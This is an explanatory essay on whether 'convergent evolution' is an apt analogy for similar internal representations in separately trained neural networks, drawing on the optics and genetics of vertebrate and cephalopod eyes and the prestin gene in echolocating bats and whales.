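# Convergent evolution as an analogy for similar representations in separately trained neural networks

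## What does it mean to say that neural networks show convergent evolution?

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose last common ancestor lacked it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have borrowed the term from biology to describe their finding that networks trained separately often come to encode things in similar ways. One example is how language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, encode numbers. A language model stores a list of values for each whole number that it reads as a single unit of text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined these lists in GPT-2, Llama-3, DeepSeek-V3 and other models, several of them quite different in design. In every model, they found that part of the stored values rises and falls in regular cycles as one counts up from 0, repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They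 call this convergent evolution and compare it to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses), which evolved independently.

"Convergent evolution" may be just a convenient label for the similarity between separately trained networks. It may also be a claim about why their representations are similar, which is much harder to defend. Distinguishing the two meanings requires some terms from both biology and machine learning.

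### The terms from biology

Vertebrates and cephalopods both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina. Their last common ancestor had at most a simple light-sensitive spot, so each lineage evolved the camera eye independently. Biologists call such traits analogous, meaning that they are similar but were not inherited from a common ancestor. Traits that two species share through common ancestry are called homologous, such as the forelimbs of birds and bats, which both groups inherited from the same four-limbed land animals.

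The wings of birds and bats, on the other hand, are analogous traits. A bird's wing consists of feathers anchored to the forearm and to fused hand bones, while a bat's is a membrane stretched across four very long fingers. The same structure is therefore homologous as a limb and analogous as a wing, so we can say whether it converged only after specifying which trait we are comparing. The same applies to neural networks, which may share a design that engineers copied and still develop matching features separately within it.

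Parallel evolution is the separate evolution of the same trait from the same starting state, often by the same genetic route. For example, insects from six orders have evolved resistance to a family of heart poisons by altering the protein that the poisons attack. Across 21 such species, 40% of the relevant changes are at just two positions in the protein. Biologists disagree on whether parallel and convergent evolution are sharply distinct. The distinction still matters for neural networks, because two networks with the same design and training data start out much more alike than the ancestors of a squid and a fish did.

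### Networks, layers and representations

An artificial neural network passes numbers that represent a text or an image through a series of layers, each made up of units (often called neurons). A unit multiplies the values it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The weights start out random. Training then changes them through a procedure called gradient descent, which runs examples through the network, scores the errors with a formula called the loss, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run is one training of a network from its own random starting weights. The seed, a number that the researcher gives to the random-number generator, determines those weights and the order of the examples.

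The transformer is the network design behind most large language models. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The transformer's layers then revise these vectors one layer at a time. Within a layer, an operation called attention brings information from other positions in the text into each vector, and a small sub-network then transforms each vector separately. The model uses the final vector at each position to predict the next token. Researchers also use "embedding" for the single vector that an encoder, a network built to summarise its input, assigns to a whole sentence or picture.

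A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network uses to encode an input at a given layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of these vectors. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

One cannot simply lay two representations side by side and compare them number by number. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, point to the most basic reason, which is that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer turns an input *x* into σ(*Ax*), where *A* holds the weights and σ is the fixed function, applied to each unit separately, and suppose the next layer multiplies the result by weights *B*. Now shuffle the units with a permutation matrix *P*, replacing *A* by *PA* and *B* by *BP*⁻¹. The outcome is

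*BP*⁻¹σ(*PAx*) = *BP*⁻¹*P*σ(*Ax*) = *B*σ(*Ax*),

exactly what it was before. The network does the same job, but what used to be unit 1 may now be unit 57. The first layer in the networks of Li and colleagues has 96 channels, which allows 96!, or about 10¹⁵⁰, equivalent orderings, and nothing in training favours one of them over another.

Embeddings can also differ by a rotation. Suppose a model with two-dimensional embeddings puts "dog" at (1, 0), "wolf" at (0.8, 0.6) and "jellyfish" at (0, 1). A second model has the same arrangement after a quarter turn, with "dog" at (0, 1), "wolf" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "jellyfish" at (−1, 0). The second model's vector for "dog" is now the same as the first model's vector for "jellyfish". But the angles and distances between the three words are the same in both models. The angle between "dog" and "wolf", for example, is about 37 degrees in each. If the weights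 of the next layer undo the rotation, the two models behave identically.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites work in which an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) aligned the word embeddings of different human languages. Researchers therefore compare the relations among many inputs rather than the raw coordinates. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (January 2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University describes this as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

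### The comparison as an argument

Biologists reason about the camera eye roughly as follows:

1. The two lineages acquired the trait independently.
2. The trait is alike in both, and too closely for chance.
3. Therefore the cause of the likeness lies in the problem that the lineages had to solve, or in the environment they lived in, and not in a shared history.

An argument from convergent evolution works by elimination. Similarity can come from common descent, chance or common pressures, so the argument first rules out descent and chance, which leaves common pressures. When the argument is applied to neural networks, training runs replace lineages and representations replace traits. The biological case supports this version only if the representations are in fact similar, their origins are independent, and the causes of the similarity are of the same kind as in evolution.

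How similar two networks' representations appear depends heavily on the measure used. Any two sets of vectors agree to some degree, so a similarity score means little without a null baseline, the score expected when the relationship being tested for is absent. Representations that match in one respect can also differ in another. Fu and colleagues found models whose number embeddings all have cycles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from only some of these models' embeddings.

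It is harder to say whether two networks are independent. Networks that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor in the ordinary sense, but they may share a design, a tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and much of their training text. Quanta Magazine explains that if strong models trained on the same data have similar representations, they may only have got better at picking up the quirks of that dataset. Similarity between models trained on different datasets is better evidence of something in the world behind the data, and similarity between a language model and an image model is better still. This reasoning underlies the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim by Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

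Much of the disagreement seems to come down to whether shared training data count as a shared environment, like sunlight for the eye, or as something closer to inheritance. The argument for convergence fails at its first step if data are closer to inheritance. It holds if they are environment, though its conclusion may be rather modest, namely that similar input produces similar results. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) addresses a version of this worry for brains and artificial networks, which might learn similar features simply because they receive similar natural images and solve similar recognition tasks. It replies that very different processes shaped the two. Evolution, bodily development and local changes at synapses produced the brain with limited energy, while gradient descent produced the network with plentiful computing power. Similarities that persist despite these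 differences are unlikely to be an accident of one training procedure.

The reply is an argument against the idea that the procedure is responsible. It is a weaker argument against the sceptic's claim that the images and tasks are responsible, since those are shared constraints too. It also doesn't work for two language models trained with the same kind of optimizer on overlapping web text, because the processes that produced them are not very different.

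The premise about causes can fail even when the other two hold. Two networks might independently develop similar representations because gradient descent tends toward certain solutions whatever the data, for some reason with no counterpart in natural selection. The term "convergent evolution" would then describe the result correctly but suggest the wrong cause.

### What corresponds to what

Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), wrote one of the most explicit versions of the comparison. Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]*, compares convergent evolution to the recurrence of the same features across models, citing dolphins and bats, which evolved echolocation independently. In both fields, he writes, an optimization process produces the same result several times. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein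 (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, make a similar connection when they describe evolution as a blind fitting process and ask whether brains, like artificial networks, learn by brute-force fitting. Some of the individual correspondences are better than others.

| Biology | Neural networks | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Training run | Loose. A lineage is a population that changes over generations; a training run adjusts a single network. |
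| Environment | Training data | Fairly good. Fu and colleagues treat properties of the data as environmental pressures, but the tokenizer and the network's design constrain the result too. |
| Selection | Loss, acting through gradient descent | Loose. Selection works through differences in survival and reproduction among variants; gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight. |
| Trait | Representation | Good for internal traits such as body chemistry, loose for abilities such as flight. |
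| Genome | Weights | Very loose. A genome guides the building of a body; the weights themselves do the network's computing. Olah likens weights to DNA in one analogy and, with a question mark, to the body in another. |

The poor match between genomes and weights matters little, because the argument about causes doesn't involve genomes. The loose match between natural selection and training loss is a more serious problem, because the argument works only if the two exert similar kinds of pressure.

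Olah sees a difficulty with the analogy, because the popular cases of convergent evolution concern what an animal can do, and he does not find it very surprising that separately trained networks acquire the same abilities. He thinks the interesting similarities are internal. He suggests that shared features resemble two organisms arriving at the same chemical, and that shared circuits resemble the same mutation arising several times. This second comparison would put shared circuits closer to parallel evolution than to convergent cases such as the octopus eye. Olah labelled the note speculative and told readers to take its analogies with a big grain of salt.

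### Who has used the comparison, and for what

Some authors use the language of convergence only to describe separately trained networks that ended up alike. Others also use it to explain the similarity, which they attribute to a shared problem or environment. The earliest uses in machine learning are descriptive, and the first hardly involves biology.

Li and colleagues introduced the phrase "convergent learning" in 2015 for the case where several networks learn largely the same features, or groups of features that span the same small subspaces. They trained four image-recognition networks with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and found that some features recur reliably while others appear in only some of the networks. They did not compare the networks to species, but by biologists' definitions their experiment is about as close to parallel evolution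 as one could get. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026), which compares transformers with another family of language models, calls the 2015 study foundational.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI made a bolder claim in *Zoom In* (2020). They proposed that corresponding features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they called universality or "convergent learning". This was the third of three claims about neural networks that they described as speculative. Their main examples were two kinds of unit in image networks. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail lies on one side and smooth texture on the other, which often marks the boundary between an object and a blurred background. Both kinds appeared in four networks of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50.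 The group also saw some low-level features recur in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. They also saw a weakness in earlier studies that had matched units across networks by correlation. A unit that detects fur and a unit that detects whole dogs will often be active on the same pictures, even though they are different features. A proper demonstration would first establish what several features do, then show that the same features form in many models, and finally show that the same weights connect them in each. It would also have to establish whether a few low-level visual features are typical or exceptional.

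*Zoom In* draws its biological analogies from cells and anatomy rather than convergent evolution. It gives a practical argument for caring about universality. If every species had cells with entirely different components, studying cells in general would make little sense. Similarly, if every network had entirely different features, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one at a time. If universality holds in its strongest form, they could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. By 2026, surveys commonly included the broader idea that different networks learn similar representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists reports of such similarities across random starting weights, network widths, designs, training objectives and even types of data, but notes that the extent of any match with brains remains controversial.

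Press coverage has used the evolutionary term more casually. In Quanta Magazine's article, "Convergent Evolution" is the heading of the section on how Huh and his colleagues came to write their paper, but the section makes no biological argument. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) uses the phrase in a different sense, applying it to the designs of the networks. It counts 14 design features, including attention, that different research groups invented three or more times. Its "lineages" are around 20 major research groups, which presumably read one another's papers, and the convergence is in what engineers invent rather than in what training produces.

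Neuroscientists have extended the term to similarities between brains and artificial networks. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* reports that the pattern of similarities among faces, recorded from electrodes in the brains of 33 patients, significantly matches the pattern in an image network that recognises faces about as well as people do. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, attribute important similarities between the two kinds of system partly to convergent evolution under architectural constraints. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and Dong, 2025) compares 630 language and image models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Better-performing models matched the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for image models. Such correlations make chance an unlikely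 explanation, but they don't show what the common pressure is.

Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024), in *Brain-machine convergent evolution*, use the analogy as a tool of explanation. They argue that a property shared by brains and artificial networks is informative because the two systems differ so much, which makes the property likely to reflect a function rather than a detail of how either system works. This answers the common objection that artificial networks are too different from brains to help us study them. The paper applies the idea to grid cells, neurons that help the brain map space, and shows that they can be modeled as the building blocks of a compressed code, much like the one in JPEG image files.

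*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson. Artificial networks with drastically different designs and training all match brain recordings about equally well. If every good system ends up with the same representations, a match between one network and the brain no longer helps neuroscientists identify what made that network brain-like. The paper also argues that strong claims of universality are wrong, because perceptual systems differ systematically. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because where convergence is real, it is evidence about the problem both systems solve, which makes it poor evidence about the mechanisms inside either one.

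Fu and colleagues also use the term as an explanation, but they name a more ordinary cause than a function of the brain or the structure of reality. They argue that their models develop the same cycles because the models share constraints from training data and tokenization. An advantage of this explanation is that researchers can test it directly by changing a constraint and checking whether the similarity disappears, as Fu and colleagues do in most of their experiments.

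## How alike are the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, and why?

The camera eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods are dark, roughly round chambers, with a lens at the front and a retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells, at the back. The octopus eye is better compared with a fish eye than with the human eye, which writers usually choose, because fish and octopuses both see under water. Several of the differences between human and octopus eyes exist because humans see in air and octopuses see in water.

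### From cornea to retina

An octopus eye and a fish eye have the same parts in the same order. In the octopus, light first passes through the cornea, a transparent cover that Hanke and Kelber (2020), in *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, describe as a fold that lies over the eyeball without being part of it. The light then crosses a small fluid-filled chamber and goes through the pupil, the opening in a ring of pigmented tissue called the iris. Behind the pupil, a ball-shaped lens hangs from another ring of tissue, the ciliary body. After passing through the lens, the light crosses a larger chamber and lands on the retina.

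The octopus eye is about 20 mm across, not much smaller than the 24 mm human eye, though the animal may weigh only a few hundred grams. Its retina holds 20 to 30 million receptor cells, packed most tightly in a horizontal band across the middle. The pupil is round in the dark and narrows to a horizontal slit in bright light, getting halfway there in about a second. Most fish can't adjust their pupils, so in this respect the octopus eye is more like a human eye than most fish eyes are.

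### Why the lens is a graded ball

The refractive index of a material measures how much it slows light. Light bends as it crosses a curved surface between two materials, and the focusing power of the surface is

(*n*₂ − *n*₁) / *r*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the indices on either side and *r* is the surface's radius of curvature. *Engineering for a clear image* gives an index of 1 for air and 1.34 for the fluid behind the cornea. With a radius of about 8 mm, the human cornea therefore has a power of roughly 42 dioptres (a dioptre is one divided by the focal length in metres). Under water, where the index outside is about 1.33, the same cornea has a power of about 1 dioptre. This is why swimmers without goggles see a blur.

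An underwater eye therefore depends on its lens, and a lens of a given width is most strongly curved when it is a sphere. According to *Refractive index gradient in the lens*, every fish lens on record is spherical or nearly so.

A uniform sphere such as a glass marble is a poor lens, however. Rays that pass near its edge strike the surface at a steep angle and bend too much, so they cross the axis closer to the lens than rays that pass near the centre. Wherever the retina sits, part of the light is out of focus. Opticians call this spherical aberration. A uniform sphere made of lens tissue would also be rather weak. Its focal length, the distance from its centre to the point where it brings parallel rays together, is

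*f* = *mR* / 2(*m* − 1),

where *R* is the radius of the sphere and *m* is its index divided by that of the surrounding fluid. In the nineteenth century the German scientist Ludwig Matthiessen measured typical indices of 1.51 at the core of a fish lens and 1.336 in the fluid around it. A uniform sphere with the core's index would have a focal length of 4.3 times its radius, which would make for a large eye with a dim image.

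A sphere whose index falls smoothly from centre to edge is better in both respects. The lower index near the edge weakens the bending where it was too strong. Because the index changes all the way through, light bends throughout the lens instead of only at its surfaces (Regini, Yagi and colleagues, 2024, *Membrane structures and functional correlates in the bi-segmented eye lens*). Animals produce this gradient by packing more protein into the inner layers. The lenses of bony fish contain about 900 mg of protein per millilitre, twice as much as the core of a human lens.

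Matthiessen found that the index of a fish lens follows roughly a parabola. With the typical values that Jagger quotes in his work on fish lenses, the index at distance *r* from the centre is

*n*(*r*) = 1.51 − 0.13(*r*/*R*)²,

which falls to 1.38 at the surface. Matthiessen also found that the focal length is about 2.55 times the lens radius, a figure now known as Matthiessen's ratio, as Posner (2026) recounts in *Contributions of aquatic organisms to understanding the vertebrate ocular lens*. A uniform sphere would need an index of 1.66 to match that. The highest value that Regini and colleagues measured in a squid lens was 1.57.

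The ratio is fairly consistent across fish. Jagger gives the full range of reported values as 2.19 to 2.82. *Rapid, Accurate, and Non-Invasive Measurement of Zebrafish Axial Length* finds that the radius of the retina is 2.324 times that of the lens in 240 zebrafish eyes of different ages, with very little scatter.

Cephalopods are harder to check because good measurements are scarce. Hanke and Kelber point out that nobody had measured the lens of the common octopus, and they warn against applying results from one cephalopod species to another. Mikroniek's *Gradient index optics* (2023) does give a refractive index range of 1.357 to 1.51 for an octopus, compared with 1.35 to 1.56 for a goldfish. If the octopus lens follows Matthiessen's parabola, tracing a ray close to the axis gives a focal length of about 2.4 radii, compared with about 2.6 for Matthiessen's typical fish. This calculation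 doesn't replace a measurement, but it puts the octopus well inside the range for fish.

The match is not perfect. A squid lens has a front and a back segment, and Regini and colleagues found that the refractive index peaks at 1.53 in the front and 1.57 in the back. Posner describes the squid lens as somewhat flatter than a fish's.

Other animals that have moved between water and land support the optical explanation. Whales and dolphins descend from land mammals but have spherical lenses, and Matthiessen showed that their eyes had acquired the optics of fish eyes. Posner reports that the lenses of frogs flatten at metamorphosis in species whose adults live on land, and stay more spherical in species that remain in the water. Sweeney, Des Marais and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution of graded refractive index in squid lenses*, call a graded lens a requirement for aquatic animals with camera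 eyes.

### Where the eyes differ

| | Human | Fish | Octopus and squid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main focusing part | Cornea | Lens | Lens |
| Shape of lens | Flattened | Sphere or nearly | Sphere or nearly |
| How the eye changes focus | Lens changes shape | Lens moves | Lens moves |
| What the retina grows from | Brain | Brain | Skin |
| Direction of receptors | Away from the light | Away from the light | Towards the light |
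| Type of receptor cell | Ciliary | Ciliary | Rhabdomeric |
| Blind spot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of lens proteins | Stress proteins, among others | Stress proteins, among others | Mainly a detoxifying enzyme |

In the table, fish eyes resemble octopus eyes in the features related to focusing under water, and human eyes in all the others. Ancestry seems to explain those other features better than habitat does.

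The direction of the receptors and the blind spot both result from how the eye forms in the embryo. Ogura, Ikeo and Gojobori (2004) note in *Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression for Convergent Evolution of Camera Eye* that the human eye forms from the neural plate, the tissue that also becomes the brain, and then induces the skin above it to make a lens. The octopus eye forms from a patch of skin that folds inward several times. In the vertebrate retina, the receptors are at the back, pointing away from the light, with several layers of nerve cells in front of them. The nerve fibres run across the front and pass through the retina to reach the brain, creating a blind spot where they leave no room for receptors. Octopus receptors point towards the light, and their fibres leave from behind in bundles of about 20, which pass through separate holes in the wall of the eye.

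The receptor cells are of different kinds too. Both kinds need a large area of membrane to hold their light-catching pigment. The ciliary receptors of vertebrates get it from an enlarged cilium, a hair-like projection of the cell. The rhabdomeric receptors of cephalopods get it from microvilli, which are tightly packed, finger-like tubes. In an octopus, the microvilli of neighbouring receptors stand at right angles to each other, which probably allows the animal to perceive the polarization of light (the direction in which light waves vibrate). Fish in shallow water typically have good colour vision, but octopus receptors contain only one pigment, and most studies have concluded that the animal is colour-blind.

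The vertebrate retina also has extra layers of nerve cells that process the signal before it leaves the eye, whereas the cephalopod retina consists mainly of receptors, which send their signals straight to large optic lobes in the brain.

Fish and octopuses both focus by moving the lens, but they use different muscles. Bony fish use the retractor lentis, which cephalopods lack. The physiologist Theodor Beer stimulated octopus eyes electrically in the 1890s and found that a ring-shaped muscle around the eyeball contracts and pulls the lens towards the retina. This works only because the octopus eyeball is very soft. Accounts differ on which way the cuttlefish lens moves. Hanke and Kelber cite a suggestion that it shifts sideways, while Regini and colleagues describe a model in which it moves towards and away from the retina.

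The most informative difference may be in the lens proteins. These proteins, called crystallins, must stay clear and dissolved at very high concentrations for the animal's whole life. Vertebrate α-crystallins evolved from proteins that protect cells under stress, and birds and some reptiles added others that began as ordinary enzymes. Squid S-crystallins evolved from glutathione S-transferase, an enzyme that helps cells deal with toxic substances. They make up about 70% of the soluble protein in a squid lens and have lost the enzyme's activity. Posner notes that one squid species has 25 of them, all descended from a single ancestral protein. The two lineages could reuse different existing proteins because a lens needs a certain density of clear protein at each depth, and several unrelated proteins can supply it.

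### What both lineages inherited

Despite these differences, the two kinds of eye share genes much older than either. The best known is *Pax6*, whose protein switches other genes on and off. Mice and people with damaged copies have reduced or missing eyes, and so do fruit flies with damaged copies of the corresponding fly gene, *eyeless*. The mammalian and fly proteins are identical at 94% of positions in one of their two DNA-binding regions and at 90% in the other.

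Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, switched on *eyeless* in parts of the fly where it is normally silent to test whether it could start an eye by itself. They bred flies that made the yeast protein GAL4 in the tissues that become wings, legs and antennae, and crossed them with flies carrying an extra copy of *eyeless* that only GAL4 could activate. All offspring of the main cross grew extra eyes when kept at 25°C. One wing had an eye with about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal fly eye. The extra eyes contained the full set of cell types, and early evidence suggested that their receptors responded to light, but it was unknown whether they were wired correctly to the brain.

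Halder and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the mouse gene. The flies again grew extra eyes, and these were faceted fly eyes. A mouse gene can thus trigger eye development in an animal whose lineage split from the mouse's more than 500 million years ago, but the kind of eye that forms depends on the animal. Squid *Pax6* also makes flies grow extra eyes.

Vertebrates and cephalopods also share an inheritance in their opsins, the proteins that detect light. Octopus photoreceptors use an R-type opsin, while vertebrate rods and cones use ciliary opsins. Both types belong to one protein family and are older than the split between the two lineages. Vertebrates still have a relative of the octopus opsin, called melanopsin, in retinal cells that help set the body clock. The two lineages seem to have started with much the same set of opsins and used different ones in their main receptors.

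Ogura and colleagues tried to measure how many eye genes octopuses and humans share. They sequenced 16,432 fragments of active genes from octopus eyes and found 2,824 distinct sequences, of which 1,052 matched a known protein. They compared these 1,052 with genes active in the human eye and found 729 in common, or 69.3%. They also searched the genomes of other animals for related genes, and concluded that 1,019 of the 1,052 already existed in the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans.

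The 1,019 genes are 97% of those compared, but Ogura and colleagues had left out the 1,772 sequences that matched no known protein, which would include any genes new to the octopus lineage. The 1,019 are only 36% of all the distinct sequences. The true share is probably between the two, since a fragment may fail to match for technical reasons.

A gene that existed in the ancestor also may not have been involved in eyes. Ogura and colleagues found 714 of the 1,019 genes in nematode worms, which have no eyes, and they acknowledge that not all the genes are specific to the camera eye. They found only 14 in the octopus and all the vertebrates they examined but in none of the other invertebrates, and five of those have a known role in camera eyes.

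The overlap in gene activity is somewhat better evidence, because Ogura and colleagues ran a control. Using a single database, they found that the octopus eye shared 162 genes with the human eye and only 44 with human connective tissue. The eye sample was about one and a half times as large, which explains part of the gap but not most of it. The choice of control is a bigger problem, because the connective tissue came from sources such as fat, bone and muscle, whereas a retina is largely nerve tissue. A comparison with the human brain would have shown how much of the overlap is specific to eyes and how much is common to nerve cells in general.

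Separately evolved eyes do not always use the same genes. Eyes have evolved at least nine times in the group that includes jellyfish. Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied three species from this group in *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*, and found that gene activity in the eye tissues was mostly specific to each lineage. The *Pax6* and octopus results therefore can't be assumed to apply to all separately evolved eyes.

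### Convergence, parallel evolution or deep homology?

Biologists have drawn three different conclusions from this evidence.

The traditional view, which *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* follows, is that vertebrates and cephalopods evolved camera eyes convergently, since their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye. The different embryonic origins of the two retinas support this view, as does the variety of eyes among other molluscs. Yoshida and Ogura (2011), in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye*, note that these include mirror, pinhole and compound eyes.

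Walter Gehring, who worked on the fly experiments, and Kazuho Ikeo argued in 1999 that the use of *Pax6* in both kinds of eye shows that they descend from one prototype eye in the common ancestor. But Ogura and colleagues, including Ikeo, point out that nobody had clearly explained how the elaborate eyes of humans and octopuses arose from that prototype. A simple ancestral eye would explain why both lineages build their eyes with *Pax6*, but not why both ended up with a graded spherical lens.

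Some biologists prefer the term parallel evolution. Regini and colleagues use it for the eye in general, which by one count has evolved more than forty times. Both lineages began with the same genes and often used them in similar ways, which supports the term, but they then diverged, with different receptor cells, embryonic tissue and lens proteins, which counts against it. Biologists also apply the labels inconsistently. Ogura and colleagues attribute the similarity largely to shared ancestral genes, which sounds like parallel evolution, but they call it convergent.

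Deep homology is a compromise between these positions, in which separately evolved organs develop under the control of regulatory genes inherited from a common ancestor. On this account, *Pax6* is homologous in squid and fish, but their camera eyes are analogous. This seems to fit the evidence best, and it removes much of the disagreement, since the single-origin argument is mainly about the regulatory gene and the convergence argument is about the finished organ.

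It is still unclear what the common ancestor used *Pax6* for. It may have had a simple eye under the gene's control, as Gehring and Ikeo believed. But *Pax6* is also active in the developing brain and nerve cord of both mice and flies, and flies that lack it die for reasons other than the missing eyes. The ancestor might have used it mainly to lay out the head and nervous system, in which case the two lineages could have recruited it for their eyes separately. *Developmental Principles* considers an unused ancestral gene set as one possible explanation of the camera eye, but concludes that there is not enough information to decide between the alternatives.

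The case for convergence is strongest for the optics. The laws of refraction leave few ways for a single lens under water to form a sharp, bright image in a small eye, and fish and squid have arrived at nearly the same one. Those laws don't determine which protein provides the refractive index or which way the receptors point, and the two lineages differ in both. Where the eyes do agree at this lower level, as with the gene *Pax6*, the similarity is inherited from a common ancestor. The optical constraint also applies only to animals that have a lens. *Nautilus*, a relative of the squid that also lives in the sea, sees through a pinhole and has no lens or cornea (Sousounis, Ogura and Tsonis, 2013, *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye*).

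## How alike is echolocation in bats and toothed whales, and how was the likeness tested?

An echolocating animal makes sounds and uses the echoes to work out what is around it. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and differences between what the two ears hear help give its direction. Most bats navigate or hunt this way at night. Toothed whales, which include dolphins, porpoises and sperm whales, do the same in water that is often too dark or murky to see in.

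Bats and toothed whales evolved echolocation separately, so it is an analogous trait. But they started with much more in common than fish and squid did before they evolved camera eyes. Both groups descend from land mammals and inherited the same kind of inner ear, along with the genes that build it. Biologists could therefore ask whether the same genes had changed in the same ways in both lineages, which is a more exact question than they could ask about the eye. The best-known study to report such shared changes lacked a proper control.

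### Producing and hearing the calls

A bat makes its calls in the larynx and sends them out through its mouth or nose. A toothed whale makes clicks by pushing air past a pair of fatty lips in its nasal passages, below the blowhole. A fatty organ in its forehead, the melon, focuses the clicks into a beam. Bats catch the echoes with large outer ears. Such ears would be of little use under water, because flesh and water carry sound so similarly that most sound would pass straight through them. Toothed whales have no ear flaps and hear mainly through the lower jaw, where fat conducts sound to the ear.

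Bats also differ among themselves. *Detecting Convergence of Amino Acid Physicochemical Properties* (Chen and Zou, 2025) describes two main branches. Bats in one branch use short, widely spaced calls that cover many frequencies, while echolocating bats in the other use longer, closely spaced calls in a narrow band. Toothed whales commonly make short clicks that cover many frequencies, so in this respect the first branch of bats is more like toothed whales than like the second branch.

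Bats and toothed whales behave very similarly when they echolocate. Both call faster and faster as they close in on prey, reaching 160 or more calls per second in the last moments, which gives them almost continuous information about the prey's position.

How many times echolocation evolved is less certain. The second branch of bats includes the Old World fruit bats, or megabats, nearly all of which do not echolocate. Either echolocation evolved twice in bats, or it evolved once and the fruit bats lost it. Chen and Zou ran their analysis under both assumptions. Echolocation has also evolved in other mammals. *Evidence for echolocation in Asian shrew moles* (2025) reports that four species of shrew mole echolocate by clicking their tongues. When the researchers tied the animals' tongues or blocked their ears, the shrew moles could no longer detect a platform. They found it again once their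 tongues were free.

### Why a whale needs a higher pitch

How small an object an echolocator can detect depends on the wavelength of its call, which is

λ = *c* / *f*,

where *c* is the speed of sound and *f* the frequency. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second in air and 1,500 in seawater. A call at 50 kHz, well above the human limit of about 20 kHz, therefore has a wavelength of about 7 mm in air and 30 mm in water.

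An object much smaller than the wavelength returns only a faint echo, because the wave passes around it almost undisturbed. For such small objects, the echo's strength rises with the fourth power of the frequency, so doubling the frequency makes the echo 16 times as strong. To get the 7 mm wavelength of the bat's call, a whale would have to call at about 220 kHz. Bottlenose dolphins click at lower frequencies, with most of the energy around 120 kHz, which gives a wavelength of about 12 mm.

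Echoes also return sooner in water, which leaves less time to process them. An echo from an object a metre away takes about 6 milliseconds to return in air and 1.3 in water. But air absorbs high-pitched sound much more strongly than seawater does, so a bat detects an insect at a few metres while a dolphin can detect a small target at around a hundred.

Bats and toothed whales thus need different sounds for air and water, but both need to hear frequencies far above the range of most mammals. Biologists first looked for shared genetic changes affecting this high-frequency hearing.

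### Prestin, the first shared gene

The cochlea, the coiled part of the inner ear, contains outer hair cells that amplify vibrations before other cells turn them into nerve signals. When the voltage across an outer hair cell's membrane changes, a protein in the membrane called prestin changes shape, which makes the whole cell lengthen and shorten in time with the sound. This increases the size of the vibration about a hundredfold, or 40 decibels.

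Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. At position 7 of the protein prestin, both echolocating bats and toothed whales have replaced asparagine with threonine. They share several other substitutions, enough to distort a family tree based on prestin. Biologists can build a tree from a single gene by comparing different species' versions of it, and most genes give roughly the accepted tree. The prestin tree instead groups the echolocating bats together, apart from the fruit bats that are closer relatives of some of them. The Scientist's *Sonar links bats and whales* reported that two independent teams then added toothed whales and found that their prestin was also strongly similar to that of echolocating bats.

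A shared substitution matters only if it changes what the protein does. *Parallel sites implicate functional convergence of the hearing gene prestin among echolocating mammals* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2014) examined this, and Chen and Zou cite it as linking the change at position 7 to better hearing at high frequencies. In laboratory tests of this kind, researchers put the amino acids found in echolocating species into the protein and measure how it responds. Allard, Sharma and colleagues, in *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast* (2025), describe the resulting changes as consistent with echolocation. Such tests are better evidence than a family tree, but they can't show how much the substitution improves a living whale's hearing.

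The timing of the changes is also unclear. *Molecular evolution of toothed whale genes reveals adaptations to echolocating in different environments* (2024) finds signs of selection at positions 7, 17, 75 and 642 of prestin. At the last three, the substitutions match those in an earlier study but occur on different branches of the whale family tree. Prestin may have kept adapting in whales long after they began to echolocate.

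Allard and Kumar (2026), in *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, suggest that the same changes to prestin recur because the protein has to move at extremely high frequencies, and few changes to such a finely tuned part would work. By contrast, many high-altitude bird species evolved haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly, but mostly through substitutions unique to each species, much as fish and squid evolved similar lenses from different proteins.

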